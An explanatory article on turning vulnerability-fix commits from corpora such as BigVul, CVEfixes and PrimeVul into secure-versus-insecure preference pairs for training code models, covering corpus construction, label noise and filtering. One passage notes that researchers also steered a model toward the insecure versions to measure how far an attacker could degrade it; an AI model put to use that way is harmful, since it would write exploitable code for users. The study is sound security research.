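# Vulnerability-fix corpora as secure-versus-insecure preference pairs

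## What a vulnerability fix and a preference pair are

A vulnerability-fix corpus is a collection of code changes that fixed security flaws. Software projects keep their history, so each fix leaves two versions of the same code, one from before the change and one from after. Corpora such as BigVul, CVEfixes and PrimeVul hold thousands of these versions. Researchers first used these corpora to build programs that detect flaws. Since about 2023, they have also used them to train language models to favour the secure version when writing code.

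Language models learn programming from huge amounts of public code, some of which is unsafe. He, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, tested four leading models of the time on tasks that left room for a security mistake, and found that they wrote secure code only about 60% of the time. Adding a request for security to the prompt did not help much. Training on real fixes is one attempt to improve on this. It is an open question whether a model trained this way learns to write secure code in general or learns only the particular repairs and types of flaw in its training data.

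### Records, commits and function pairs

The CVE Program's *Terminology* defines a vulnerability as a flaw that someone can exploit to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. The program is an international effort to catalogue these flaws. It gives each one an identifier, such as CVE-2025-46833, and people call the entry "a CVE". Abdullahi (2026) reported in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* that the year's new entries had passed 100,000 by mid-November.

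The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) lists every CVE and adds details to many of them, such as severity scores. The details that matter most here are links to an open-source project's code and to the exact change that repaired the flaw, which are added to the record after the repair (Bhandari, Naseer and Moonen, 2021, *CVEfixes*). Until April 2026, the US standards agency NIST, which runs the database, aimed to analyse every entry. It now adds details only to entries that meet its priority criteria, because submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025 (NIST, 2026). Anyone building a corpus can therefore no longer count on NIST's own additions for every CVE.

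A CWE is a category of weakness in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a list of more than 400 categories that the US non-profit MITRE maintains. One CWE covers many CVEs. MITRE's *CWE-326*, "Inadequate Encryption Strength", covers encryption that is sound in theory but too weak for the data it protects, and it includes two flaws recorded in May 2025. NVD's *CVE-2025-46833 Detail* describes a small Python demonstration program whose RSA encryption an attacker might break by brute force. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-46833* (2025), the entry for the same flaw at Spain's national cybersecurity institute, has the label CWE-326. NVD's *CVE-2025-4894 Detail* describes a function that generates RSA keys in an unrelated login server, also under CWE-326. NVD's record for CVE-2025-46833 contains the identifier of the change that fixed the flaw, but its record for CVE-2025-4894 has no such link, so a program that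 collects fixes from the records would miss that flaw.

Programmers record their changes with a version-control program, usually Git. Each recorded change is a commit, which *gitglossary(7)*, Git's own glossary, defines as a single point in the project's history. A diff is the list of lines that differ between two such points, with a minus sign before each removed line and a plus sign before each added one. A fix commit is a commit that repairs a vulnerability, or that somebody says repairs one. Here is the diff of a very small fix, which will serve as the example from here on:

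```diff
-    key = RSA.generate(bits=1024)
+    key = RSA.generate(bits=2048)
```

He and colleagues adapted it from a real commit to a copy of django-oidc-provider, a program that handles logins for websites. According to django-oidc-provider's *Server Keys*, the program uses its RSA keys to sign or encrypt ID tokens, small records that identify the logged-in user to a website. Longer RSA keys are harder to break, and 1024 bits is shorter than experts now recommend. He and colleagues searched public commits for messages that suggested a fix, rather than starting from CVE records. They then ran CodeQL, a static analyser that searches code for flaws without running it, on the project before and after each promising commit. CodeQL has a separate rule for each kind of flaw. GitHub's *Use of a weak cryptographic key*, which documents one such rule for the programming language Go, sets the minimum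 for RSA at 2048 bits.

To turn a fix commit into training data, a collection program fetches the project's code from before and after the commit and extracts every function that the commit changed. The old and new versions of each function form a function pair. A commit that changes five functions yields five pairs, even if some of those functions had nothing to do with the flaw.

### From a function pair to a preference pair

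A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. A function pair supplies the two answers but not the prompt. To get the prompt, He and colleagues gave GPT-4 both versions of each function and had it write an instruction describing what they had in common, without mentioning security. For the RSA pair, the instruction is: "Write a Python function that generates an RSA key."

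The chosen answer, after a line that loads the RSA library, is the version from after the fix:

```python
def handle(self, *args, **options):
    key = RSA.generate(bits=2048)
    return key
```

The rejected answer is the version from before it:

```python
def handle(self, *args, **options):
    key = RSA.generate(bits=1024)
    return key
```

The instruction deliberately does not mention security. If it asked for a strong 2048-bit key, a model could produce the right answer just by following the instruction, and the training would do little for the ordinary case, in which the user doesn't think to ask for secure code.

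A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far. After `bits=` in the RSA function, both 1024 and 2048 are plausible continuations, and training can change how likely each one is.

Supervised fine-tuning shifts them by imitation. The trainer supplies the instruction and the secure function, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make each token of that function more probable at its position. This training does not use the insecure function. Much of the adjustment goes to tokens such as `return key`, which are the same in both versions and do not affect security.

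Preference training uses both functions. The algorithm computes the probability the model assigns to each whole answer, then adjusts the weights to raise the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's. In the RSA pair, everything before the number cancels out, because the model gives identical text identical probabilities. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a widely used method, measures the gain against a frozen copy of the model, so any lead the chosen answer had at the start doesn't count. The method that He and colleagues developed falls between imitation and preference training, because it promotes the secure tokens and penalises the insecure ones but never compares the two answers directly.

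Companies that build chat assistants usually collect preferences by asking people to pick the better of two answers. In a vulnerability-fix pair, the researcher infers the preference afterwards from a change made to repair software. The programmer who changed 1024 to 2048, for example, was fixing a login system. A researcher can also treat the insecure version as the preferred one. *Large Language Models for Code* (He and Vechev, 2023) used the same pairs to steer a model towards the insecure versions as well, to measure how badly an attacker could degrade it.

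### The assumption behind the method

Using a vulnerability fix as a preference pair assumes that the old version is insecure, the new version is secure, and the difference between them is what the model should learn. He and Vechev observed the last of these in their training data, where the edited code determines whether the whole program is secure and the untouched code is neutral. But they had selected those 803 pairs by hand, after throwing out commits in which the observation did not hold, so it can't be assumed to hold in a corpus that nobody has inspected.

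The RSA pair fits the assumption about as well as any pair could, but even there "secure" has a limited meaning. He and colleagues ran their CodeQL check separately for each type of flaw, so a function counts as secure when the analyser no longer finds that one type. A function with a 2048-bit key could still write the key to a public folder. The label also depends on current standards. MITRE's advice for CWE-326 is to use encryption "currently considered to be strong", and Encryption Consulting, a security firm, notes that a NIST draft plan would disallow RSA after 2035. The pair therefore records only that the second version is safer than the first on this one point, by present standards.

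Most pairs are also much messier. In He and colleagues' data, the changed tokens make up about 9% of the program on average. The functions in He and Vechev's set average 95 lines, and in a function that long, a reader may need some time to work out which edits removed the vulnerability.

The assumption can fail in several ways:

- the label can be wrong, because the commit changed something that had nothing to do with security;
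- the same pair can turn up repeatedly, so that one repair gets far more weight than the others;
- the prompt can be missing, or can leave out what the function needed (`handle(self, *args, **options)` is how a Django command begins, and a request for an RSA key gives no reason to write it);
- the lesson can be too narrow, as with a fix that He and Vechev found in the network tool tcpdump, which relied on a check that only tcpdump has.

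Narrowness is the hardest of these to see from the data alone, because several lessons fit the same pair equally well. A model trained on the RSA example might learn to put 2048 after `bits=` in Python. It might learn that RSA keys need at least 2048 bits, and apply that in Go, where the call looks different. Or it might learn to match key length to the encryption method and current advice. These lessons give different answers outside the example. The NVD entry for CVE-2025-46833 recommends at least 2048 bits for RSA but only 256 for elliptic-curve encryption, which can use shorter keys, so a model that had only learned to prefer the number 2048 would be no help there. Telling the lessons apart requires tests on code and weaknesses that the training data did not contain.

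### Why researchers mine real fixes

Researchers could avoid some of these problems by writing examples themselves or having a language model write them. The first reason to use mined pairs, which are taken from real commits, is that the code is real. Bhandari and colleagues contrast such code with the Juliet Test Suite, a set of programs made for testing static analysers. Critics have objected that Juliet's flaws are not very diverse, and that many are artificial and do not occur in actual software.

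The fixes also come from people who were maintaining a running project. A model-written repair may remove the flaw but break the function, whereas a maintainer who does that will usually hear about it from users. User feedback doesn't guarantee a good fix, but it is a check that invented examples never get.

The data is also publicly available, because NIST publishes the whole NVD and open-source projects publish their histories. Bhandari and colleagues released their collection program along with their data, and in 2021 it could rebuild the corpus from scratch in at most 15 hours. Their first release covered 5,365 CVEs from 1,754 projects. Because the repositories are public, a language model may already have been trained on them and may be able to reproduce parts of them. That is one reason He and Vechev tested their models on scenarios written by hand.

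### Detecting flaws, repairing them and writing secure code

A single function pair can serve three different tasks. With the RSA example they look like this:

| Task | What the model receives | What it should produce |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | One version of the function | A verdict: flawed or not |
| Repair | The 1024-bit version, already identified as flawed | The 2048-bit version |
| Generation | The instruction alone | A function with a long enough key |

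Bhandari and colleagues built CVEfixes with detection and repair in mind, both of which start from existing code. Generation, as He and Vechev point out, concerns code that the user is about to write, and it is the reverse of detection, since a detector takes a program and judges whether it is secure, while a generator is asked for a secure program and has to write it. They also argue that generation needs less data. The model can already write code, so training only has to make it favour one version, whereas detection and repair are new tasks that it must learn from the examples. That argument helps explain why they could work with 803 pairs.

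The purpose of training on preference pairs is to make a model write secure code. Detection experiments give indirect evidence of this by indicating what the model has learned from the data. A model that cannot tell a function from its repaired version has probably not learned what the repair was for. Success at detection is weaker evidence, because a model may recognise a flaw when asked about it and still introduce it when writing code. Khoury and colleagues found something similar in 2023, in a study that He and colleagues cite. ChatGPT wrote code below minimal security standards in 16 of 21 cases, and corrected only 7 of them after further prompting.

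## How the corpora are built from vulnerability records and commit histories

Most researchers find fix commits by following links from published vulnerability records to the code. Others search commit histories directly, which can also find fixes for flaws that never received a CVE. Both methods lose fixes at every step, and those that remain are far from a random sample of security fixes.

### Starting from vulnerability records

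Bhandari and colleagues built CVEfixes with a program that works its way from the record down to the function:

1. It downloads the NVD's feed, a set of files with one record per CVE, and skips every record that has no link to a fix.
2. It reads the fix commit's identifier from each remaining record and makes a temporary copy of the project's repository.
3. It saves every file that the commit changed, before and after, together with the diff. A classifier called Guesslang works out which programming language each file uses.
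4. It extracts the changed functions from those files and saves both versions.

The results go into a relational database, with separate tables for CVEs, CWEs, repositories, commits, changed files and changed functions. Two more tables link CVEs to commits and to CWEs. The links need their own tables because one commit can fix several CVEs, and one CVE can take several commits to fix.

The old and new versions of a function sit in separate rows of the `method_change` table, and a flag marks the row from before the fix. Anyone who wants pairs has to put them back together, with a query along these lines:

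```sql
SELECT pre.code AS rejected, post.code AS chosen
FROM method_change AS pre
JOIN method_change AS post
  ON pre.file_change_id = post.file_change_id
 AND pre.name = post.name
WHERE pre.before_change = True
  AND post.before_change = False;
```

This query matches functions by name, so it can pair the wrong functions in languages that allow several with the same name. It also finds no partner for the many functions that fixes added, removed or renamed. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (Kaniewski, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) reports that version 1.0.8 of CVEfixes stores 277,948 functions, 45.5% of them vulnerable. The corpus therefore holds about 25,000 more new versions than old ones, and this surplus can't be paired.

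Because links to fixes are added late, the program rereads every record each time it runs. This makes the corpus easy to update. Version 1.0.8 includes CVEs published up to July 23, 2024, while BigVul, which has no such program, stops in 2019.

Most CVEs are excluded at the first step. Many concern commercial software whose code is not public, and others lack a link. The first release of CVEfixes drew on every record from 2002 to June 2021 and contained 5,365 CVEs, while Kaniewski and colleagues report that over 40,000 were published in 2024 alone.

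Bhandari and colleagues also lost fixes by collecting only from GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket, which hosted just over 80% of the linked fixes. They left out older sites such as SourceForge and projects that run their own servers. *MegaVul* (2024) describes a later C and C++ corpus that reduces this loss by following links to 28 hosting sites.

Extracting functions then discards any change outside a function, such as an edit to a configuration file. A repair can also span several functions, none of which shows the flaw by itself. *Data and Context Matter* (Safdar, Mateen et al., 2025) cites a study in which 16.7% of CVEs had patches that did not map cleanly to a single function.

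### BigVul, CrossVul and DiverseVul

BigVul came a year before CVEfixes and covers only C and C++. Fan, Li and colleagues (2020) describe it in *A C/C++ Code Vulnerability Dataset with Code Changes and CVE Summaries*. They collected identifiers, severity scores and summaries from the CVE database, downloaded the GitHub repositories that the entries linked to, and extracted the code changes. They found 3,754 vulnerabilities in 348 projects.

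BigVul is a table in which each row has the old version of a function in one column (`func_before`) and the new version in another (`func_after`). This format is easy to use, but most rows can't serve as preference pairs. Safdar and colleagues count 188,636 functions, of which only 10,900 are labeled "vulnerable". Nearly all the others are functions that the fix commit did not touch, so their two versions are identical. They are still useful as harmless examples for a detector.

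BigVul's preprocessing also stripped some functions of their return type, the word at the start of a C function that specifies what kind of value it returns. This defect matters more for writing code than for detecting flaws. Nepal, Aryal and colleagues (2026), in *Metrics Failure in LLM-Based Code Vulnerability Repair*, had three language models repair 203 BigVul functions and then tried to compile the results. Missing return types caused between 15% and 19% of the failures. In at least 96% of those cases, the return type was already missing from `func_before`, and the models had copied the omission.

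The effect on a trained model depends on the training method. If `func_after` has the same gap, a model that imitates the new versions will learn to write C that does not compile. A preference loss is less affected, because an opening shared by both versions cancels out. Draper, an older C and C++ corpus, also has missing return types, according to Bhandari and colleagues, and *MegaVul* lists incomplete and wrongly merged functions among BigVul's faults.

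*CrossVul* (Nikitopoulos, Dritsa and colleagues, 2021) is built the same way but keeps whole files. The researchers took the GitHub links from NVD entries, discarded broken ones, and saved each changed file as it stood before and after the commit, leaving out files with "test" in their names. Using whole files keeps the code around the flaw and meant they didn't have to write a parser for each of more than 40 languages. But a whole file makes a long answer to a prompt, with the repair somewhere inside it. Nikitopoulos and colleagues list the file-level labels as a limitation and suggest splitting the files into functions.

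DiverseVul, a C and C++ corpus from 2023, relies more on developers' own issue trackers. It labels the old version of whatever a vulnerability-fixing commit changed as vulnerable, and everything else as safe. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, describe this rule as common to BigVul, CrossVul, CVEfixes and DiverseVul.

### Searching commit histories

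The alternative is to look for commits whose messages suggest a security fix. Devign, a 2019 corpus, searched the histories of C projects such as the video tool FFmpeg for security-related keywords and had researchers check the results by hand. VUDENC, a Python corpus that supplied some of He and Vechev's 803 pairs, also comes from a keyword search.

Commit messages are a weak signal of whether a commit fixes a vulnerability. Nikitopoulos and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell the messages of known security patches from those of random commits in the same projects. The best classifier was 84% accurate on a test set with equal numbers of each. In a real project, known security patches made up only about 0.8% of commits. If the classifier were equally accurate on both kinds, only about 4% of the commits it flagged there would be security patches, so commits found by searching messages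 need a second check. Devign's commits were reviewed manually, but so many were still unrelated to security that Ding and colleagues later left the dataset out of PrimeVul.

He et al. automated the second check for their training method, SafeCoder. They started with more than 145 million commits from public GitHub projects. Their first filter compared each commit message with keywords for each CWE. It also removed commits that changed more than 40 lines or more than two files, on the assumption that large commits mostly add features or reorganise code. About 150,000 commits passed, roughly one in a thousand.

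This filter misses fixes with uninformative commit messages, some of which are deliberately uninformative. Bhandari and colleagues point out that a security commit can reveal a vulnerability before its CVE appears, so maintainers have a reason to be vague. The size limit also excludes many fixes. Fix commits in the first release of CVEfixes changed 3.3 files on average, although a few very large commits raise the average.

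The next step, running CodeQL on the code before and after each commit, succeeded for only about 25,000 of the 150,000 candidates. Most of the others failed because CodeQL could not find the libraries that the project depended on. These failures were unrelated to security and were probably most common in old and abandoned projects.

A commit counted as a fix only if it reduced the number of CodeQL findings for one type of flaw from at least one to zero. A change like the RSA fix meets this condition as long as the project has no other short keys. Of the commits that CodeQL could analyse, 4.9% met it, which gave 1,211 samples.

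Two CWEs were heavily overrepresented among the samples from GitHub. He et al. reduced the number of samples for the most common combinations of CWE and language, and removed a few that CodeQL had probably misjudged. They also added ten samples of CWE-476, in which a program dereferences a null pointer, because the ones from GitHub were too similar. The final set has 465 pairs, about one for every 300,000 commits searched.

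### Flaws that an analyser cannot confirm

The CodeQL check keeps out many commits that fix nothing, but it also limits the corpus to flaws that CodeQL can detect. If no rule exists for a flaw, CodeQL flags nothing in the old version and the commit fails the check. This excludes most errors that depend on what a program is for. If a website shows one customer's invoices to another, the code may look ordinary, and an analyser cannot determine who was supposed to see what.

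Some real fixes fail because CodeQL still reports a problem afterwards. A commit that repairs one of three SQL injections in a project doesn't bring the count to zero. A complete repair also fails if CodeQL raises a false alarm of the same type elsewhere. False alarms are common. Safdar and colleagues cite an analysis of open-source embedded software in which about 23% of CodeQL's reports were wrong. A fix like tcpdump's can also fail, because CodeQL may not recognise a project's own safety check as protection, though losing such narrow fixes matters little for preference training.

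He and colleagues also used CodeQL to grade the code their trained models wrote, so a flaw that CodeQL can't detect is missing from both the training data and the test.

The second check can also use a language model instead of CodeQL. For CleanVul, a 2024 corpus, a language model scored how likely each change was to be a vulnerability fix. This does not require installing each project's libraries, and the model can in principle recognise flaws that no rule covers. However, its score is a judgement about the text of a change, whereas CodeQL applies a fixed rule that anyone can rerun.

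### PrimeVul and other merged corpora

Several newer corpora reuse data from older ones. Ding and colleagues made PrimeVul by merging the commits in BigVul, CrossVul, CVEfixes and DiverseVul, removing duplicates and applying stricter labelling rules. It contains 6,968 vulnerable functions and 228,800 harmless ones, all in C or C++.

The important part for preference training is a subset of 5,480 pairs. Ding and colleagues matched each vulnerable function with its repaired version and kept the pair only if the two shared at least 80% of their text. They wanted a hard test for detectors, which tend to classify similar functions the same way. They left out the other 1,488 vulnerable functions, which either changed too much or had no repaired version, for instance because the fix deleted the function.

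The 80% rule also suits preference training, because a small difference leaves less room for unrelated edits. But the rule is relative to the function's length. A ten-line repair passes in a 200-line function and would probably fail in a 15-line one, so the subset favours long functions, where a model has more surrounding code to process for each fix.

*Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Li, Bui and colleagues, 2025) built TitanVul by merging seven corpora, including PrimeVul, CleanVul and SafeCoder's data. Removing duplicates and having language models review the remaining pairs reduced the total from 304,726 to 38,863. Safdar and colleagues merged ten C and C++ corpora into VulGate and added new samples up to May 2025.

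The table lists the main corpora. Its last column, the one that matters for preference training, gives the number of pairs. For BigVul, CVEfixes, DiverseVul, CleanVul and the combined SafeCoder set, this is the number left after Li and colleagues removed repeated, unchanged and contradictory pairs. For CrossVul, it is the number of whole-file pairs, without that cleaning. Any of these pairs may still be mislabeled.

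| Corpus | Size as released | Languages | Unit | CWEs | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 188,636 functions | C, C++ | Function | 91 | 10,281 |
| CVEfixes 1.0.8 | 277,948 functions | 27 languages | Commit, file, function | 272 | 17,235 |
| CrossVul | 27,476 files | More than 40 | File | 168 | 13,738 |
| DiverseVul | 348,987 functions | C, C++ | Function | 150 | 13,964 |
| MegaVul (April 2024) | 353,873 functions | C, C++ | Function | 176 | At most 18,000 or so |
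| PrimeVul | 235,768 functions | C, C++ | Function | 140 | 5,480 |
| He and Vechev's set | 1,606 functions | C, C++, Python | Function | 9 | 803 |
| SafeCoder's own pairs | 465 pairs | C/C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python, Ruby | Function | 23 | 465 |
| SafeCoder plus He and Vechev's set | 1,268 pairs | The same six | Function | 25 | 1,238 |
| CleanVul | 42,063 pairs | C/C++, C#, Java, JavaScript, Python | Function | Not stated | 42,063 |
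| TitanVul | 38,863 pairs | Several | Function | Not stated | 38,863 |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would count many fixes more than once. Sources also disagree about some sizes. Li and colleagues count 4,704 pairs in PrimeVul, while Ding and colleagues report 5,480. Kaniewski and colleagues give CleanVul only 11,632 functions, possibly because they used a stricter cut-off on the language model's score.

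### Which flaws and languages dominate

Li and colleagues found that the most common flaws in BigVul and PrimeVul are memory errors, such as reading past the end of a block of memory (CWE-125) or writing past it (CWE-787). CleanVul and SafeCoder's data lean towards web flaws, especially cross-site scripting (CWE-79), in which an attacker gets a script into a page that other people view, and SQL injection (CWE-89), in which an attacker's input becomes part of a database command.

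Most of this follows from the choice of programming language. C and C++ let a program read or write outside the memory it has set aside, whereas Python, JavaScript and Ruby normally prevent it. Programmers also seldom write websites in C. Of SafeCoder's 465 pairs, 341 are in Python, JavaScript or Ruby and only 53 are in C or C++. Cross-site scripting and SQL injection together account for 143. The RSA example falls under CWE-326, which has only seven pairs, in Python, Go and Java. He and colleagues made the mix of languages more even by adding He and Vechev's 803 pairs, 417 of which are in C or C++.

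A few projects also supply a large share of the data. In the first release of CVEfixes, the Linux kernel accounts for 973 of the 5,365 CVEs. GeniXCMS, a program for managing websites, is not among the ten projects with the most CVEs, but its fixes involved 14,235 functions, 28% of the total. A model trained on a random sample of all the functions would be trained on more from GeniXCMS than from Linux. The choice of unit may also explain why Bhandari and colleagues, who counted CVEs, found cross-site scripting to be the most common flaw in CVEfixes, while Li and colleagues, who counted functions, describe a concentration of SQL injection.

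A corpus can include many CWEs but cover most of them poorly. CVEfixes has 272, but Kaniewski and colleagues found that most have very few examples. In the six corpora whose CWE labels Li and colleagues examined, the five to ten most common categories typically made up 55% to 80% of the samples. Merging the corpora didn't help much. In the merged data, the most common of MITRE's 25 most dangerous weaknesses had 166 times as many examples as the rarest, hard-coded credentials (CWE-798). Li and colleagues stress that such a flaw can be catastrophic despite being rare in the data.

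When a combination of CWE and language had fewer than 20 samples (40 for general-purpose models), He et al. duplicated samples at random until it reached that number. In tests on StarCoder-1B, a small coding model, this raised the average security rate and made it vary less between training runs. But copies don't add variety. SafeCoder's data has only one pair for CWE-732, which concerns files that the wrong people can open, so a model may see that one repair 20 or 40 times and no other example of the flaw.

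The CWE labels can be out of date, because the NVD revises them and the corpora keep the old ones. Li and colleagues compared the labels with the NVD's records of December 2024 and found that they matched for 75% of PrimeVul's samples, 71% of BigVul's and only 43% of DiverseVul's.

Categories also overlap. CWE-125, reading out of bounds, is a special case of CWE-119, which covers any operation outside the limits of a block of memory. Each has about 400 CVEs in CVEfixes. A researcher who removes CWE-125 from the training data to test whether a model generalizes to it, but leaves CWE-119 in, may well still be training the model on out-of-bounds reads.

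## Label noise: changes in a fix commit that do not fix a vulnerability

Every function that a fix commit changed is usually labelled vulnerable, but this label is often wrong. A programmer who repairs a flaw may also update a test, rename a variable or adjust the functions that use the repaired one, and some commits in the corpora repair no vulnerability. Researchers call these errors label noise. In BigVul, the wrong labels may well outnumber the correct ones.

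### How many labels are wrong

Checking a whole corpus by hand would take too long, so researchers check a sample. Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023), in *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, drew 70 functions labeled vulnerable from each of four datasets, including BigVul and Devign. Two of them read the vulnerability report, the commit message and the changed lines, and independently judged whether the change was related to the reported flaw. They then discussed their disagreements. Their initial agreement was 0.627 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, which suggests that the question is hard even for people who work in software security.

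They judged 38 of the 70 BigVul labels (54.3%) to be correct. Of the 32 errors, 15 came from commits unrelated to the vulnerability, which had entered BigVul through a wrong link. Another 9 were cleanup changes, which accommodate a fix (by adding a parameter, for example) but do not touch the flaw itself. The remaining 8 were irrelevant edits, such as style changes. Many of the wrong links concern Chromium, the project behind the Chrome browser, which supplies 36% of BigVul's vulnerable functions. BigVul's creators looked for fixes on GitHub, but Chromium's main repository is not hosted there.

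Chen, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *DiverseVul*, reported a much lower label accuracy for BigVul, 25%. They examined 50 functions labelled vulnerable from their own corpus and 50 from BigVul, CVEfixes and CrossVul combined. They judged the labels correct for 60% of the functions from DiverseVul, 51.7% from CVEfixes and 47.8% from CrossVul. The figures for the three older corpora depend on very few functions. The percentages fit 32 functions from BigVul, 29 from CVEfixes and 23 from CrossVul, with some functions in more than one corpus.

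Ding and colleagues repeat these numbers in their PrimeVul paper and add their own audit of 50 functions from each dataset. For most datasets, three people judged each function and the majority decided. The 803 pairs that He and Vechev selected by hand had the most accurate labels, with 94% correct.

Most of the gap between 54.3% and 25% probably comes from different definitions of a correct label. Croft and colleagues asked only whether a change was relevant to the reported flaw, and when they could not decide, they counted the label as correct. One of their doubtful cases was a function that calls a vulnerable function. Chen and colleagues treated the caller as harmless. They also rejected a label if the flaw was spread over several functions and nobody could recognise it from the labelled function alone. Such flaws made up 15.6% of their BigVul sample, and functions changed only to stay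 consistent with a fix made up another 9.4%. Counting both groups as correct would raise their figure from 25% to 50%, close to Croft and colleagues' 54.3%. Chance may account for some of the difference, since the samples are small, but it is unlikely to explain all 29 percentage points.

The stricter definition is better for preference training. If a commit only adds a parameter to a calling function, the new version of that function is no more secure than the old one, so there is no reason to prefer it.

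A third audit falls between the other two. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) had two security researchers spend more than 150 hours examining 100 functions per dataset. They found that 39% of the BigVul labels were correct. Structural changes caused 29 of the 61 wrong labels, unrelated edits caused 19, and commits that fixed no vulnerability caused 13. An example of a structural change is when a programmer fixes a buffer overflow by passing the buffer's size to a function. Every function that calls it must then change too, and the usual rule marks them all as vulnerable.

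| Audit | Functions examined | BigVul | DiverseVul | Devign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croft and colleagues | 70 per dataset | 54.3% | – | 80% |
| Chen and colleagues | 50 from DiverseVul, about 32 from BigVul | 25% | 60% | – |
| Ding and colleagues | 50 per dataset | – | – | 24% |
| Risse and colleagues | 100 per dataset | 39% | 65% | 47% |

The results for Devign range from 24% to 80%, so percentages from different audits should not be compared. Comparisons within a single audit are more reliable. For instance, DiverseVul was considerably cleaner than BigVul in both audits that covered them.

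Small samples also leave wide margins of error. One of PrimeVul's two labelling rules, described below, scored 92%, or 46 correct labels out of 50. The 95% confidence interval for that result (by Wilson's method) runs from about 81% to 97%, so a set of 5,000 pairs could contain from about 150 to 950 wrong ones. The interval for He and Vechev's 94% is 84% to 98%. The two intervals overlap almost completely, so the audit can't show that pairs selected by hand are cleaner than pairs selected by this rule.

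### What the other changes are

*CLEANVUL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined 136 changes that did not fix a vulnerability, all from supposed fix commits. Tests made up 41.2% of them. Programmers often add a test with a fix to check that the flaw does not return. Another 38.2% were ordinary bug fixes or new features. Support changes, such as adapting code to a newer version of a library, accounted for 14.7%. Refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) accounted for 5.1%, and the one remaining change updated documentation.

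One of the "bug fixes" comes from a computer game project called SiegeWar. Its commit message mentions removing a check on attacks against peaceful towns. The word "attack" was enough for a keyword search to classify the commit as a security fix. This is the change:

```diff
-    if (defendingTown.isNeutral())
+    if (SiegeWarSettings.getWarCommonPeacefulTownsEnabled() && defendingTown.isNeutral())
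```

The old code blocked every attack on a neutral town, but the new code does so only if the game's "peaceful towns" setting is on. This would be a harmful preference pair because the chosen answer contains a weaker check than the rejected one, and training on it would push a model slightly towards making checks conditional.

Many commits are tangled, meaning they combine a real fix with other changes. In ThingsBoard, another project that Li, Zhang and colleagues looked at, a single commit added protection against cross-site scripting, corrected a licence notice, added a test and removed unused imports. The usual rule would label every function changed in that commit as vulnerable.

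The proportions depend on how the researchers found the commits. Li, Zhang and colleagues used a keyword search, which picks up many ordinary bug fixes. A corpus built from CVE records should contain fewer of those and relatively more side effects of real fixes, like the structural changes that Risse and colleagues found in BigVul. CrossVul leaves out test files, so it should contain few tests.

He and Vechev give three examples of commits that were unsuitable for their training set, each for a different reason. The first is from VUDENC, whose keyword search had classified it as a fix for path traversal, a flaw that lets an attacker reach files outside a permitted folder. The commit message contained the words "path" and "fix", but the commit only changed a directory name in a list of licence folders.

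The second example, from the malware scanner YARA, does fix a vulnerability, but the same commit also replaces the macro `IS_WORD_CHAR` with a function, a change unrelated to security. The third is the tcpdump-only fix mentioned earlier. The repaired code calls `ND_TCHECK_16BITS` before reading a two-byte checksum from a network packet, to prevent a read past the end of the data. The fix is correctly labeled, but a model that learned to use this call in other programs would write code that does not compile.

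The audits check whether the old function was vulnerable, which is enough for training a detector. The last two examples show that it is not enough for preference pairs, because a model trained on a pair learns from every difference between the two versions. If a commit repaired a real flaw but also rewrote half of the function, the label would be correct and the pair would still be poor training data. The share of clean preference pairs in a corpus is therefore probably lower than its share of correct labels.

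### How researchers filter the pairs

The oldest remedy is to read the commits. He and Vechev first excluded corpora that covered only two or four projects or types of flaw, because they wanted fixes that would be useful in everyday programming. That left CrossVul, BigVul and VUDENC. They then read the commits for the flaws they were studying, kept the function pairs that were true security fixes, and left out false matches, refactoring and fixes that only made sense in one project. They thought no automatic method could detect these problems accurately enough.

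The dataset covers nine CWEs, all among MITRE's 25 most dangerous weaknesses. Each had more than 40 usable fixes and could be tested for automatically. The dataset keeps 803 of the 15,207 pairs in the same commits, or about 5%. This selection makes the data clean but narrow. SQL injection alone accounts for a quarter of the pairs, and flaws that are rare in the source corpora or hard to test for are excluded. Leaving out project-specific fixes removes lessons that don't transfer, but it also favours flaws with a standard remedy, such as passing user input through a well-known cleaning function.

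PrimeVul's creators wanted similar accuracy without the manual work. Ding and colleagues noticed that most labelling errors came from commits that changed several functions, and they wrote two rules to deal with this:

- Under ONEFUNC, a function counts as vulnerable if it is the only function that the security commit changed.
- Under NVDCHECK, a function counts as vulnerable if the NVD's description of the flaw mentions it by name. It also counts if the description names its file and no other function in that file changed.

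Suppose a commit changes `read_header` in `image.c` and two functions in `main.c`. ONEFUNC excludes all three functions. Under NVDCHECK, `read_header` passes if the NVD description mentions it or just `image.c`, but the two functions in `main.c` do not get a "vulnerable" label. If the description mentions neither the function nor the file, PrimeVul leaves out the whole commit.

In the PrimeVul audit, 86% of the ONEFUNC labels and 92% of the NVDCHECK labels were correct. Both rates are far higher than those for the corpora that PrimeVul draws on. With 50 functions audited per rule, the difference between the two rules could easily be due to chance.

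A program can apply these rules to thousands of commits, but they discard a lot of good data. DiverseVul alone has 18,945 functions labeled vulnerable. If 60% of those labels are correct, as Chen and colleagues estimated, it contains more than 11,000 vulnerable functions. PrimeVul draws on DiverseVul and three other corpora, yet keeps only 6,968. Removing duplicates explains some of the reduction, but the rules probably also excluded thousands of real fixes.

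The losses are also greater for some types of flaw than for others. ONEFUNC excludes every flaw whose repair changes more than one function, which includes many design errors, such as a permission check missing from several places. It also excludes a simple repair if the programmer tidied up a neighbouring function in the same commit. NVDCHECK can recover some of these, but only if the description of the flaw is specific about its location. It is easier to be specific about a memory error at one line than about a weakness in how a system handles logins. PrimeVul therefore contains mostly local repairs, and a model trained on it may learn little about security that depends on several functions working together.

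Neither rule checks what a commit changed inside the function. If a programmer fixes a flaw and renames ten variables in the same function, the pair passes. The 80% rule for PrimeVul's paired subset removes the worst of these cases.

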